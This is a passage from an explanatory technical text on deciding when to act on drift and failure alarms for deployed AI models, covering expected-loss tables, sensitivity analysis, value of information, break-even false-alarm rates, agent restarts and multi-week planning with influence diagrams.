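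Katz had tuned both CUSUM and the simpler policy to keep total losses low, so both policies reflected those losses without calculating an expected loss at each step. That calculation is only as good as its estimate of the harm from waiting. It also treats the choice as a single step, though the chance to decide again later can change the threshold.

### Whose losses count

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose scoring a deployed AI system by the value it delivers minus its expected costs. They warn that these costs will be the operator's own, such as refunds, fines and legal exposure, unless someone specifies otherwise. A system can then seem efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate or have no legal claim. They would instead count the damage to everyone affected. They would count a mistaken refund only for its net damage, because most of the money has only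 changed hands.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a security breach that costs a company *L* and costs society (1 + *e*) × *L*, where *e* measures the additional harm to outsiders. In this model, a company that ignores the additional harm deploys at least as much AI as would be best for society, and often more. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the argument to the release of models that make cyberattacks easier. The costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and companies do not fully account for them when deciding on release and access.

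Leaving out harm to people outside the company can change which action has the lowest expected loss. Suppose a faulty update left in service causes 100 units of harm, 60 of them to outsiders, and the operator counts only the other 40. The expected loss from continuing after an alarm then drops from 26.7 to 15.6, which is below the 16.6 for rollback, so the operator would leave the model running.

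Pausing a model also harms people outside the company. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that a careless shutdown could cause major disruption for users, clients and services that depend on the model. According to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a guide to handling incidents with advanced AI models, it could break applications built on the model, and in some industries it could cause deaths or serious economic damage. The company may also lose customers to competitors. As more applications come to depend on a model, the losses from a pause grow, and so does the pressure on the company to avoid one.

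A company therefore has reasons to underestimate the harm from a faulty model and to overestimate the cost of a pause, and both errors favour leaving the model in service. Abbas and colleagues argue that the operator should not set the figures alone. Regulators, independent overseers or the communities that bear the risk could help set them. At a minimum, the operator should publish the figures with reasons so that others can challenge them.

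Preparation can also reduce the actual loss from a pause. *Deployment Corrections* recommends arranging fallback systems in advance and contacting safety-critical customers first. It also suggests writing exceptions into contracts that promise a minimum level of service, so that a company is not under pressure to redeploy a dangerous model to meet its obligations. If a fallback cut the loss of a pause from 20 to 15 units, pausing would replace rollback as the best response to an alarm.

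### Rare catastrophes

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a frequent but mild harm may matter less than a rare catastrophic one. In an expected-loss calculation, the rare harm can outweigh everything else. Suppose a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000 units could happen whenever any version of the model is in service. Without this risk, rollback's expected loss after an alarm is only 3.4 units lower than pausing's, so pausing becomes the best action once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 3.4 in a million. An operator is unlikely to know whether the true probability is one in a million or ten in a million.

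Abbas and colleagues respond by summing only the harms that can be defensibly measured in a common unit. For the others, such as severe medical errors, they set a maximum probability and choose the best system among those that stay within it. A harm gets a limit by default if people did not accept the risk or if any conversion to that unit would be guesswork. Much of the harm from a faulty update might meet one of these conditions, and the 100 units in the loss table would then have to be split to separate that harm from the rest.

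Terho and colleagues' method can instead focus on the worst outcomes by optimising the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average result in a chosen share of cases with the worst results. After an alarm, the average loss in the worst tenth of cases is 100 from continuing, 60 from retraining, 38 from rolling back and 20 from pausing. An operator who cared only about those cases would pause. The method can also impose maximum probabilities like those Abbas and colleagues propose.

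Both approaches still require judgement to choose the limit or the share of worst cases. A limit on the probability of a catastrophe is hard to apply when nobody can estimate that probability. Limits can also conflict. If pausing a model could endanger a hospital's patients and running it could endanger other people, every action might break a limit.

### Invented numbers and sensitivity analysis

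A reader could fairly object that losses like these are made up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that the parameters of its own model of harm from AI agents "are not estimated anywhere" and that its figures only illustrate the shape of the relationship. A calculation to one decimal place can make guesses look like measurements. Abbas and colleagues therefore treat a good score as a disclosure of what someone assumed about harm, not as proof that the harm is acceptable.

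Katz replies, in the earlier paper, that rough numbers are better than implicit ones. An operator who ignores an alarm has already judged the losses without writing that judgement down. Katz recommends doubling and halving each loss to see whether the decision changes. This is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's results depend on its inputs. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012) shows how to compute the exact range over which one input can vary, with the others fixed, without changing the best strategy.

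For the decision to roll back after an alarm, changing one entry at a time gives these ranges:

| Entry | Value in the table | Rollback stops being best | Best action then | Can doubling or halving change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all states | 20 | below 16.6 | pause | yes |
| Roll back, no fault | 8 | above 14.2 | pause | yes |
| Roll back, changed inputs | 38 | above 50.2 | pause | yes |
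| Retrain, update fault | 60 | below 34.3 | retrain | yes |
| Continue, update fault | 100 | below 45.5 | continue | no |
| Roll back, update fault | 10 | above 28.2 | pause | no |
| Retrain, no fault | 12 | below 3.2 | retrain | no |
| Continue, changed inputs | 30 | never | none | no |
| Retrain, changed inputs | 14 | never | none | no |

The loss assigned to a pause deserves the most attention, because reducing it by less than a fifth would be enough to change the decision. Halving or doubling the 100 units assigned to leaving a faulty update in service would not change the decision, although people would probably argue more about that number.

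That harm also contributes 2 units to the loss from rollback and 48 to the loss from retraining. If these contributions change in proportion to the harm, rollback remains best as long as the harm from an uncorrected update is between about 44 and 1,000 units. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying rough factors to estimate the harm from deployed models only to the nearest order of magnitude, which could be precise enough here.

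Changing one entry at a time can also make a decision look more robust than it is. Bhattacharjya and Shachter distinguish this kind of analysis, which identifies the critical inputs, from varying several inputs together, which tests the model's overall robustness. If every loss from rollback were 10% higher and the loss from pausing 10% lower, pausing would have a slightly lower expected loss than rollback (18.0 compared with 18.3). When the two are this close, choosing the wrong one would add little to the expected loss.

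Sensitivity analysis cannot reveal a fault or an affected group that the table leaves out, or settle a dispute about how much a harm matters. Katz accepts that some organisations will never agree on what loss to assign to an outdated model, because its effects are too diffuse or contested. These organisations can still work out which assumptions would make each policy right, and argue about those instead of the alarm threshold.

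## When acting on an alarm is worth it

A detector is useful only if its readings lead the operator to better actions. Decision analysts measure this with the value of information, which is how much the expected loss falls when the operator can make an observation before choosing.

### The value of the weekly detector

To find the value of an observation, the operator solves the influence diagram twice, with and without the information arc that makes the observation available. The value is the difference between the two expected losses, as Shachter (2013) explains in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*. The table shows this calculation for the weekly detector, using the loss table from the previous section.

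| What the operator knows | Best policy | Expected weekly loss | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | always continue | 3.20 | 0 |
| Alarm or no alarm | roll back after an alarm | 2.33 | 0.87 |
| Strength of the alarm | roll back after a strong alarm only | 2.29 | 0.91 |
| The fault state itself | the right repair for each fault | 0.76 | 2.44 |

Without the detector, the operator always continues and loses an average of 0.02 × 100 + 0.04 × 30 = 3.20 units a week. The detector reduces this to 2.33, so it is worth running if it costs less than 0.87 units a week. An operator who always knew the fault state would still lose 0.02 × 10 + 0.04 × 14 = 0.76 units from repairing real faults. The detector therefore provides a little over a third of the value of perfect knowledge.

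An observation has no value if the operator would do the same thing whatever it showed. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, used this principle to choose what to show NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. Their measure also counts the time needed to read data against its value. The operator keeps the model running after a weak alarm from the weekly detector, just as after no alarm, so all the detector's value comes from strong alarms.

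### Investigating first

After an alarm, rolling back at once has an expected loss of 16.6. If staff could first identify the fault instantly and without error, the operator would choose the right repair each time, and the expected loss would be 0.184 × 10 + 0.276 × 14 = 5.7. Such an investigation is therefore worth up to 10.9 units. After a week without an alarm, it would be worth only 0.7, because continuing is almost always right anyway.

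Real investigations take time. Suppose a faulty update does 10 units of harm a day and changed inputs do 1. If the model stays in service after an alarm, each day of investigation adds 0.184 × 10 + 0.276 × 1 = 2.1 units to the expected loss. A one-day investigation is then worth at most 8.8 units, and one that takes more than about five days is worse than rolling back immediately. Mistaken diagnoses would further reduce the value of investigating.

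The loss from waiting also depends on what the system does in the meantime, as Horvitz and Seiver (2013) point out in *Time-Critical Action*, a paper on emergency medicine and other urgent decisions. If the operator rolls back before investigating, and the newer version can return to service without further loss, the expected loss is about 12.2 units plus 0.3 for each day of investigation. If the newer version stays in service during the investigation, the expected loss is 5.7 units plus 2.1 a day. Rolling back first is therefore better if the investigation will take longer than about three and a half days.

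*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows that as delay reduces the benefit of acting, the probability needed to justify acting rises. If a faulty update has been in service for five days, half of its 100 units of harm has occurred. Rolling back now saves 40 units instead of 90, so the probability of an update fault needed to justify a rollback rises from 8% to 17%.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

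The detector's value depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. The next table varies that rate and leaves everything else in the example unchanged.

| False-alarm rate | Probability of no fault after an alarm | Best response to an alarm | Expected weekly loss | Value of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | pause | 1.68 | 1.52 |
| 1% | 19% | pause | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| 5% | 54% | roll back | 2.33 | 0.87 |
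| 10% | 70% | roll back | 2.70 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 78% | roll back | 3.08 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 82% | continue | 3.20 | 0 |

When the false-alarm rate is below about 2.4%, pausing is best because the operator does not know which repair the model needs, as is also the case after alarms from two independent detectors. Between 2.4% and about 16.6%, rollback is best because an unnecessary rollback causes a smaller loss than an unnecessary pause. Above that, ignoring the alarms is best.

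The break-even false-alarm rate is 16.6%, above which acting on alarms is worse than ignoring them. In an average week, rolling back after alarms caused by a faulty update saves 0.016 × 90 = 1.44 units. Rolling back after alarms caused by changed inputs wastes 0.024 × 8 = 0.19 units, which leaves a gain of 1.25. Rolling back after false alarms, at a false-alarm rate of *F*, wastes another 0.94 × 8 × *F* = 7.52 × *F* units. This loss equals the gain when *F* is 1.25 ÷ 7.52, or 16.6%.

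An operator who keeps rolling back when the false-alarm rate is 20% has an expected loss of 3.46, which is higher than with no detector. Extra information can hurt an operator only if they use it incorrectly, for example by relying on the wrong error rates.

The break-even rate falls as faults become rarer. If both faults were half as common, it would fall to about 8%, because there would be half as many true alarms to offset the false ones.

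### Choosing the alarm threshold

An operator can usually reduce false alarms by raising the detector's alarm threshold, but the detector will then miss more faults. The ROC curve plots the true-alarm rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It describes only the detector, so choosing the best point on it also requires the losses and the base rate.

Take the case with one kind of fault, which has base rate *p*. As in the previous section, *C* is the extra loss from acting when there is no fault, and *B* is the extra loss from waiting when there is one. Lowering the threshold slightly raises the true-alarm rate by a small amount Δ*T* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*F*. The change saves *p* × *B* × Δ*T* and costs (1 − *p*) × *C* × Δ*F*, so it is worthwhile as long as

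Δ*T* ÷ Δ*F* > ((1 − *p*) × *C*) ÷ (*p* × *B*).

The left side is the slope of the curve. On a typical curve, the slope is steep at high thresholds and flattens as the threshold falls, so the best threshold is where the slope equals the right side. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives an example in which sound cases outnumber faulty ones by five to one. If both errors are equally bad, the best point has a slope of 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, so the operator should accept many more false alarms.

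The weekly detector has two kinds of fault, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the operator can keep the current threshold, which raises both weak and strong alarms, or choose a higher one, which raises only strong alarms. Rolling back after weak alarms would save 0.36 units a week on faulty updates but waste 0.10 on changed inputs and 0.30 on false alarms, so the higher threshold is better by 0.04 units a week.

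Some detectors have no useful threshold. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (Agosta and Horton, 2023) gives a manufacturing example in which only 2% of widgets are good. Selling a good one gains 50 and selling a bad one loses 70. By the slope formula, the company should sell none unless the model that selects widgets for sale picks good ones at a rate at least 69 times the rate at which it picks bad ones. The two models in the example only just meet this requirement.

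A common shortcut is to choose the threshold with the largest difference between the true-alarm and false-alarm rates, which is called Youden's index. Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that this implicitly assumes a ratio of losses, which depends on the base rate. The assumed loss from a miss is three times that from a false alarm if a quarter of cases are faulty, but only a third of it if three quarters are. For the weekly detector, Youden's index would select the lower threshold (67% minus 5%) over the higher one (40% minus 1%), although the higher one has the smaller expected loss.

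### Restarting an AI agent

Recent experiments have tested whether acting on alarms helps AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) consider a monitor that predicts when an agent's current attempt will fail. After an alarm, the agent abandons the attempt and restarts the task with the remaining budget.

Let *p* be the probability that the current attempt would fail if it continued, *T* the monitor's true-alarm rate and *F* its false-alarm rate. Let *s* be the probability that a fresh attempt would succeed within the remaining budget. There are two ways an alarm can change the result:

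- With probability *p* × *T*, the monitor correctly flags a failing attempt. The chance of success rises from 0 to *s*.
- With probability (1 − *p*) × *F*, it wrongly flags an attempt that would have succeeded. The chance of success falls from 1 to *s*, a loss of 1 − *s*.

Adding the two effects gives

gain in success rate = *p* × *T* × *s* − (1 − *p*) × *F* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose that half of all attempts would fail and that the monitor has a true-alarm rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It is then right 90% of the time, and the gain from restarting simplifies to 0.5 × *s* − 0.05, where *s* is the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds. With the monitor's accuracy fixed at 90%, restarting on an alarm lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if a fresh attempt never succeeds, leaves it unchanged if a fresh attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and raises it by 35 points if a fresh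 attempt succeeds 80% of the time.

Rearranging the formula shows that restarting helps only if *s* is greater than the share of alarms that are false. The gain is at most *p* × *s*, even with a perfect monitor, so monitoring adds no successes on tasks the agent can never solve, though stopping early may still save money. The derivation assumes that the fresh attempt is independent of the abandoned one and starts from the task's original state, and that monitoring uses none of the budget.

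Jain and Vedam also ran a coding agent 194 times on 19 programming problems from SymPy, an open-source mathematics library. They used rules instead of training a monitor. The simplest rule treated an attempt as stalled if it had not solved the problem after 16 calls to the model, and restarted it with the 14 calls left in its 30-call budget. They estimated the rule's effect from recorded 30-call attempts.

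On the first seven problems, the rule raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 82.86% to 85.14%, a gain of 2.29 percentage points. The whole gain came from one failed attempt, the only one of five at its problem that was still unfinished at call 16. The other four had succeeded quickly. Averaged over the seven problems, this contributes 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.29 percentage points.

For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same rule reduced the success rate from 68.57% to 26.29%. This model worked more slowly, and many of its successes came after call 16. The gain for Luna did not recur on 12 further problems. Luna solved seven of them every time by call 15, so the rule had no effect on those. On the other five, its only success in 25 attempts came at call 23, and the rule would have prevented it.

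Jain and Vedam then checked whether their data could show which action, restarting or continuing, was better in individual cases. They compared the two at six points in the attempts, separately for each problem and model. The evidence was not strong enough to certify the better action in any of the 103 comparisons where at least one attempt was still running. Their test is deliberately cautious, and five attempts per problem is very few. The result leaves open which action is better in each case, but it shows how much data an operator would need to justify a restart rule for a particular task.

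Another experiment in the same study shows why operators should measure results instead of counting alarms. Many long attempts ended because the agent repeatedly sent badly formatted commands. Clearing the conversation while keeping the agent's edits eliminated this problem, which had ended 90% of attempts. However, the agent went from solving one problem in 20 attempts to solving none, and the average cost rose by 57%.

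### Why the response matters

An accurate monitor can sharply lower an agent's success rate if the agent responds badly to interruption. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. On one set of questions, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at about 70%.

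Vasudev and colleagues recommend testing an intervention before deployment by running about 50 tasks with and without it. If *R* is the share of failing runs that it rescues and *D* is the share of successful runs that it spoils, intervening helps when the normal failure rate exceeds *D* ÷ (*R* + *D*). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and spoiled about 56% of successful ones, so the threshold was 82%. The agent normally failed 89% of the time, so intervening was expected to help. In the full test, the largest statistically clear gain in success rate was 2.8 percentage points.

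A better response can make even frequent false alarms acceptable. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) set a coding monitor to interrupt about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch barely changed the success rate, from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new attempt could inspect and reuse the abandoned attempt's edits, the rate rose to 71.8%.

A monitor can also learn to predict which response will help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs up to a chosen point, then compared the results of continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Among runs with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating a risk score could not separate these cases. Training the monitor to predict the value of a handover instead of the chance of failure reduced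 the average shortfall relative to the best action from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where completing a task was worth about 1.

### The price of a false alarm for robots

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated break-even rates for monitors of simulated robot arms. They saved the state of the robot and its controlling model throughout 1,562 attempts at handling objects. They then ran 128,340 continuations from these saved states, in which the robot either carried on or tried a fixed recovery manoeuvre first. This showed what each response could have achieved from the same situation.

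In one test condition, 66 attempts failed. Only 14 of them had a point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded (at least a 50% chance, on a cautious estimate). Allowing the recovery manoeuvre as well raised this number to 34. But the manoeuvre made success less likely with two deliberately weakened versions of the controlling model.

For a third response, stopping and resetting the robot, the researchers derived a formula from ordinary records of attempts. In words,

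break-even false-alarm rate = (failures ÷ successes) × (average saving per failure ÷ extra cost per false alarm).

The saving is the robot time that would otherwise be spent on attempts that fail, averaged over all failures, including the missed ones. A false alarm adds the time for a reset and a new attempt, minus the time saved by stopping the old one.

They assigned a loss of 1 to each reset and 0.1 to the time a typical successful attempt takes. One of the two main models had 0.159 failures for every success. One monitor caught 88% of these failures, on average 87 steps before they would have timed out, which reduced the loss by 0.079 per failure. Each false alarm added a loss of 1.24. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore 0.159 × 0.079 ÷ 1.24, or 1.01%. For the other model, it was 0.45%.

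The monitor's target false-alarm rate was 5%, but its actual rates on new attempts were 7.25% and 7.04%. Acting on its alarms was worse overall than never intervening. Even with an ideal detector that recognised every failing attempt at the start, acting on alarms would be worthwhile only up to a false-alarm rate of 2.0% to 3.3%.

These low figures depend on the chosen costs and on the type of failure. Every failed attempt ran out of time, so stopping early saved time but prevented no damage. The monitor remained a net loss even when the researchers made robot time five times as expensive relative to a reset. When they chose alarm thresholds to minimise cost, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on new attempts in five of eight cases.

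Acting on alarms was worthwhile in some harder conditions. Where failures were more common, one type of monitor reduced costs in three of six tests. Using the recovery manoeuvre instead of a reset reduced the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a benefit for either of the two main models.

### From one task to a whole service

The same calculation applies to a deployed model. An operator needs the base rate, both alarm rates, and an estimate of what the response achieves when the alarm is true and when it is false. The results for agents and robots also give good reason to doubt a detector tested only for accuracy. However, the numbers in those results do not transfer to deployed models, for three reasons.

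First, a restarted agent may succeed by luck where the first attempt failed, but an earlier version of a model either has the fault or does not, so rolling back to it again would not help. The success probability *s* in Jain and Vedam's formula is close to 1 if an update caused the fault and close to 0 if changed inputs did, so the operator needs to know which cause is likely.

Second, a failed task usually wastes one attempt, but a faulty service can harm many users until someone replaces it. For the first robot model, a false alarm lost about 14 times as much as a correct one saved. In the loss table, rolling back a faulty update saves 11 times as much as a needless rollback loses. This difference is the main reason the break-even rate is 16.6% for the weekly detector and only about 1% for the robot. A company whose customers depend heavily on the current version could have a much lower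 break-even rate.

Third, an operator cannot rerun last week with the same users and try the other action. Rollbacks of a whole service are also much rarer than runs of a coding agent, so evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. The closest substitute for a rerun is a canary release, in which a new version serves a small part of the traffic before it replaces the old one, so the operator can compare the two under the same conditions. Sadeghian and colleagues added a canary stage with rollback to a policy of retraining after alarms. At the retraining cost they used for this test, the net benefit fell on 11 of 13 data streams and rose on one. The largest drop in accuracy was smaller on six streams, so the canary gave some protection against bad updates, but usually not enough to justify adding it.

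Cloud companies have more experience with alarms about whole services. *Gandalf* (2020) describes a Microsoft system that decides whether to stop the release of new software across the Azure cloud. Over more than 18 months, 92.4% of its alarms about one class of releases were correct, and it missed no release that caused a major outage. At that rate, stopping a release is worthwhile unless a needless stop does more than about 12 times as much harm as a correct one prevents. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers check their alarms against later events, such as whether a team released the same change again after a rollback. Both systems monitor ordinary software releases, where a fault often shows up quickly as errors or crashes, whereas a faulty AI model can keep running normally while it gives harmful answers.

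## Deciding again and again while the model stays in service

The calculations so far treat the response to each alarm as a single choice. In practice, the detector gives another reading a week later, and this week's choice affects what the operator will find then. An influence diagram can represent this by repeating the four basic nodes for each week and adding arrows between the copies.

### A diagram over several weeks

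One new arrow runs from this week's fault state to next week's, because a fault usually lasts until someone repairs it. Another runs from this week's action to next week's fault state, because a rollback or retraining may remove a fault or introduce one. The operator then tries to minimise the sum of the weekly losses.

The diagram also needs an arrow from the action to next week's reading. During a pause the model receives no requests, so the detector raises no alarm whatever the fault state, and the posterior stays the same unless staff investigate. A pause therefore stops the harm but also cuts off the data that would show whether the pause was necessary. The operator can recover some of this evidence by sending the model copies of users' requests and checking its answers without showing them to users, but these checks cannot show how users would have reacted.

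Other evidence arrives late even while the model is in service. A bank may need weeks to learn which payments were fraudulent. In the diagram, the true outcomes of one week are a chance node with an information arc to the decision of a later week. Sadeghian and colleagues build this delay into their system by measuring accuracy only up to the latest case with a known outcome, while checking inputs up to the present. The system can therefore detect a broken data feed at once, but it detects a fall in accuracy only after the delay.

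The weekly detector example can be extended to two weeks. After a weak alarm, the best single choice was to continue, with an expected loss of 14.2. Suppose the operator continues and reads the detector again a week later. As before, a faulty update does 10 units of harm a day and changed inputs do 1, so by the second reading a faulty update has 30 of its 100 units of harm left and changed inputs have 23 of their 30. If no new fault appears and the detector's errors in the two weeks are independent, the expected losses from then on are as follows.

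| Second reading | Probability | Continue | Pause | Roll back | Retrain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 77% | 3.3 | 20 | 10.7 | 12.8 | continue |
| Weak alarm | 11% | 18.1 | 20 | 22.3 | 17.3 | retrain |
| Strong alarm | 12% | 24.3 | 20 | 21.7 | 24.4 | pause |

To solve the two-week diagram, the operator starts with the second decision and works backwards. Harm in the first week averages 6.8 units, and taking the best action after each possible second reading adds another 6.8. The total of 13.6 is 0.6 units lower than the expected loss from continuing without a second decision. The reduction is small because a faulty update does most of its harm before the second reading, so daily readings would reduce the loss more.

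### What the operator remembers

It is better to continue after one weak alarm, but to retrain if a second weak alarm follows a week later. An operator who kept no record of the first alarm would follow the one-week policy, which is to continue after a weak alarm and roll back after a strong one. The expected loss would then be 13.9, so forgetting the first reading removes half the benefit of the second.

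Ordinary influence diagrams make a no-forgetting assumption, which means that whoever makes a later decision remembers all earlier decisions and observations. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2000) drops this assumption. In its limited-memory influence diagrams (LIMIDs), the decision-maker knows only the quantities that have an information arc into the decision being made.

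Their example is a pig breeder who raises pigs for four months and then sells them. A pig may catch a disease that lowers its price. Once a month a vet gives each pig an unreliable test and decides whether to treat it. The breeder keeps no records for individual pigs, so the vet knows only the latest result. An operator whose on-call staff change every week and leave no notes has much the same problem with a deployed model.

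Nilsson and Lauritzen solve such diagrams one decision at a time, starting with the last. They find the best policy for that decision, turn it into a chance node that follows the policy, and then do the same for the decision before it. This gives the best overall strategy only if the best policy for each decision does not depend on the policies for earlier ones. Influence diagrams with no forgetting always meet this condition, but the pig breeder's diagram does not, because how likely a pig is to be ill in the third month depends on how readily the vet treated pigs in the first two, and the vet has no records to consult.

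However, remembering everything is often unnecessary. The same paper gives a test for identifying information arcs that can be removed without loss because the remaining information already covers what matters. In an example with four decisions, removing such arcs reduced the largest group of variables the computation had to handle together from six to four.

### Planning with a posterior

An operator who knows all the probabilities in the diagram can discard old readings and keep only the current posterior, because it summarises them. This is the central idea of a partially observed Markov decision process, the standard model for repeated choices about something hidden. The hidden state changes at each step with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Each step also produces a noisy observation and a loss. The diagram over several weeks has this form if the operator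 forgets nothing and the probability tables stay the same.

Let *b* be the current posterior and *V*ₙ(*b*) the smallest expected loss over the next *n* weeks. Then

*V*ₙ(*b*) = minimum over *a* of [expected loss of *a* this week + sum over *r* of P(*r* | *b*, *a*) × *V*ₙ₋₁(*b*′)],

where *b*′ is the posterior after action *a* and reading *r*. The first term is the loss that the one-week calculation already counts. The second accounts for how the action changes the fault and for what the operator will learn from the next reading. Continuing can therefore be worth a small extra loss this week if the next reading is likely to settle which repair the model needs.

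Planning several weeks ahead is difficult because there are so many possible plans. With four actions and three possible readings, a three-week plan must specify one action now, one for each reading next week and one for each pair of readings the week after. Each of these 13 choices has four options, so there are 4¹³, or about 67 million, possible plans. A four-week plan has 40 choices, so there are about 10²⁴ plans. If the operator remembers only the latest reading, there are about a million four-week plans.

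Finding the best strategy is still hard when memory is limited, even though good algorithms do not check every plan. In *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011) prove that the problem is NP-complete even when the diagram has no loops, even when the direction of its arrows is ignored, and each variable has at most three values. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the diagram grows. They also show that an efficient method can get as close as desired to the best strategy if the diagram is nearly tree-shaped and its variables have few values. Their exact algorithm solved randomly generated diagrams with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies. A diagram for one detector over a few months is well within that size, but these results do not guarantee that the algorithm would solve it in a reasonable time.

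Published systems for managing deployed models use simpler rules instead of the full calculation. These rules differ in how far ahead they look and whether they account for costs.

### Acting on a bound on the current error

Drift2Act, the system built by Lamaakal and colleagues, looks one step ahead. At each step it updates its posterior over the kinds of drift, including no drift. It first accounts for the chance that one state has changed into another since the last step, then applies Bayes' rule to the new monitor readings. The researchers estimated the probabilities for this update from artificial drifts they added to each dataset.

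The system then requests the right answers for 8, 32 or 64 recent cases, with more requests when the monitors show a large change or the error may be near the limit. From this sample it computes an upper bound on the error rate over a window of 1,024 cases:

upper bound = error rate in the sample + √(ln(π²*n*² ÷ 6*δ*) ÷ 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of sampled cases and *δ* is the probability of failure allowed for that step. The allowances over all steps add up to 5%, so there is at least a 95% chance that the bound holds at every step.

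If the bound is at most 20%, the system chooses among minor actions: do nothing, recalibrate the model's confidence, adjust the model slightly to recent inputs, or request more labels. It picks the one with the highest expected net benefit. The posterior matters because an action's benefit depends on what has changed. In the researchers' simulations, adjusting the model reduced the error rate by 7 percentage points when the inputs had changed but by only 3 when the right answers had changed.

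If the bound is above 20%, a fallback such as human review takes over, and the system schedules a rollback, or retraining if it has rolled back too recently. This order is fixed, so the posterior does not affect the choice between the two main repairs. By the system's estimates, retraining helps more than rollback for every kind of drift, but at eight times the cost. In the weekly example, an operator following this rule would roll back even when almost certain that the inputs had changed.

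Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on images of tissue from several hospitals, where moving from one hospital to the next caused the drift.

| Policy | Steps with error above 20% | Steps to recover | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Withhold uncertain answers | 14 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Adjust the model constantly | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
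| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

On a second set of images, which switched between styles such as sketches and paintings, Drift2Act had one unsafe step, compared with 11 without the bound. On the hospital images, replacing the posterior over kinds of drift with a single drift score led to four unsafe steps and lengthened recovery from 62 steps to 90. Requesting labels at a constant rate led to two unsafe steps. Increasing the label delay from 50 steps to 100 led to one unsafe step and lengthened recovery to 78 steps.

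When the system withholds answers, the count of unsafe steps includes only errors in the answers the model still gives. A system can therefore reduce this count by handing over more cases, and the comparison does not include how many cases each policy handed over.

These results also conflict with the published settings. With 64 labels, the formula adds at least 31 percentage points to the sample error rate, so the bound would be above 20% even if all 64 answers were right, and the model would never leave its fallback. Even with no errors, getting below 20% would take about 180 labels. The costs are inconsistent too. Constant adjustment costs 1 unit per step, so a total of 58 would cover only 58 steps, fewer than the policy took to recover from one drift. The experiments evidently used settings that the paper does not describe, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

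The reasoning behind the bound is sound under its assumptions, the most important of which is that the system samples cases uniformly at random from the window. If staff label only the cases that look suspicious or are easy to check, the guarantee no longer holds. Lamaakal and colleagues suggest reserving some labels for random checks and using the rest for diagnosis.

The bound also applies to the average error rate over the window, not the current rate. Suppose a fault suddenly raises the error rate from 5% to 50%. The average over 1,024 cases passes 20% only when about 340 of them come from after the fault. With labels arriving 50 cases late, this takes about 390 cases. A shorter window would react faster but leave fewer cases to sample.

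### Trying out the new model before adopting it

Sadeghian and colleagues' system, Retrain-Alert-Rollback, puts its safeguards around retraining. It works in four stages:

1. **Conditions for retraining.** A detector must have signalled drift, at least 70% of the labels for the training data must have arrived, and accuracy must have fallen by at least 5 percentage points. If there is a signal but another condition fails, the system alerts staff and monitors the model more closely.
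2. **A small trial.** The new model answers 20% of requests until 300 of its answers have labels.
3. **A full trial.** The new model answers all requests until another 600 have labels, while the old model runs in the background for comparison.
4. **Adoption, rejection or rollback.** The system rolls back during either trial if the new model does clearly worse than the old one or worse than always guessing the commonest answer, or if the inputs look corrupted. A new model that avoids rollback must still show some evidence of being better.

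For that evidence, the system uses only the cases in which exactly one of the two models was right. If the new model was right in *w* of these and the old one in *l*, the system adopts the new model when (*w* − *l*) ÷ √(*w* + *l*) is at least 1. For example, a score of 60 to 45 gives 1.46, which is enough, but 55 to 50 gives only 0.49.

After a rollback caused by corrupted inputs, the system does not retrain until 200 cases in a row look clean or a long time limit expires. If the rollback happened because the new model was worse, the wait is shorter, and the system can end it early if accuracy falls sharply.

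These separate waits made no measurable difference in the planned test, because an unrelated rollback upset the intended timing. The researchers then built a data stream in which a real drift followed soon after a period of corruption. In all 30 runs, the system with a single fixed wait was still locked when the drift arrived, while the system with separate waits could respond. Accuracy was 67% with separate waits and 62% with the single wait. This shows that separate waits can help, but the researchers chose the timing to make them matter.

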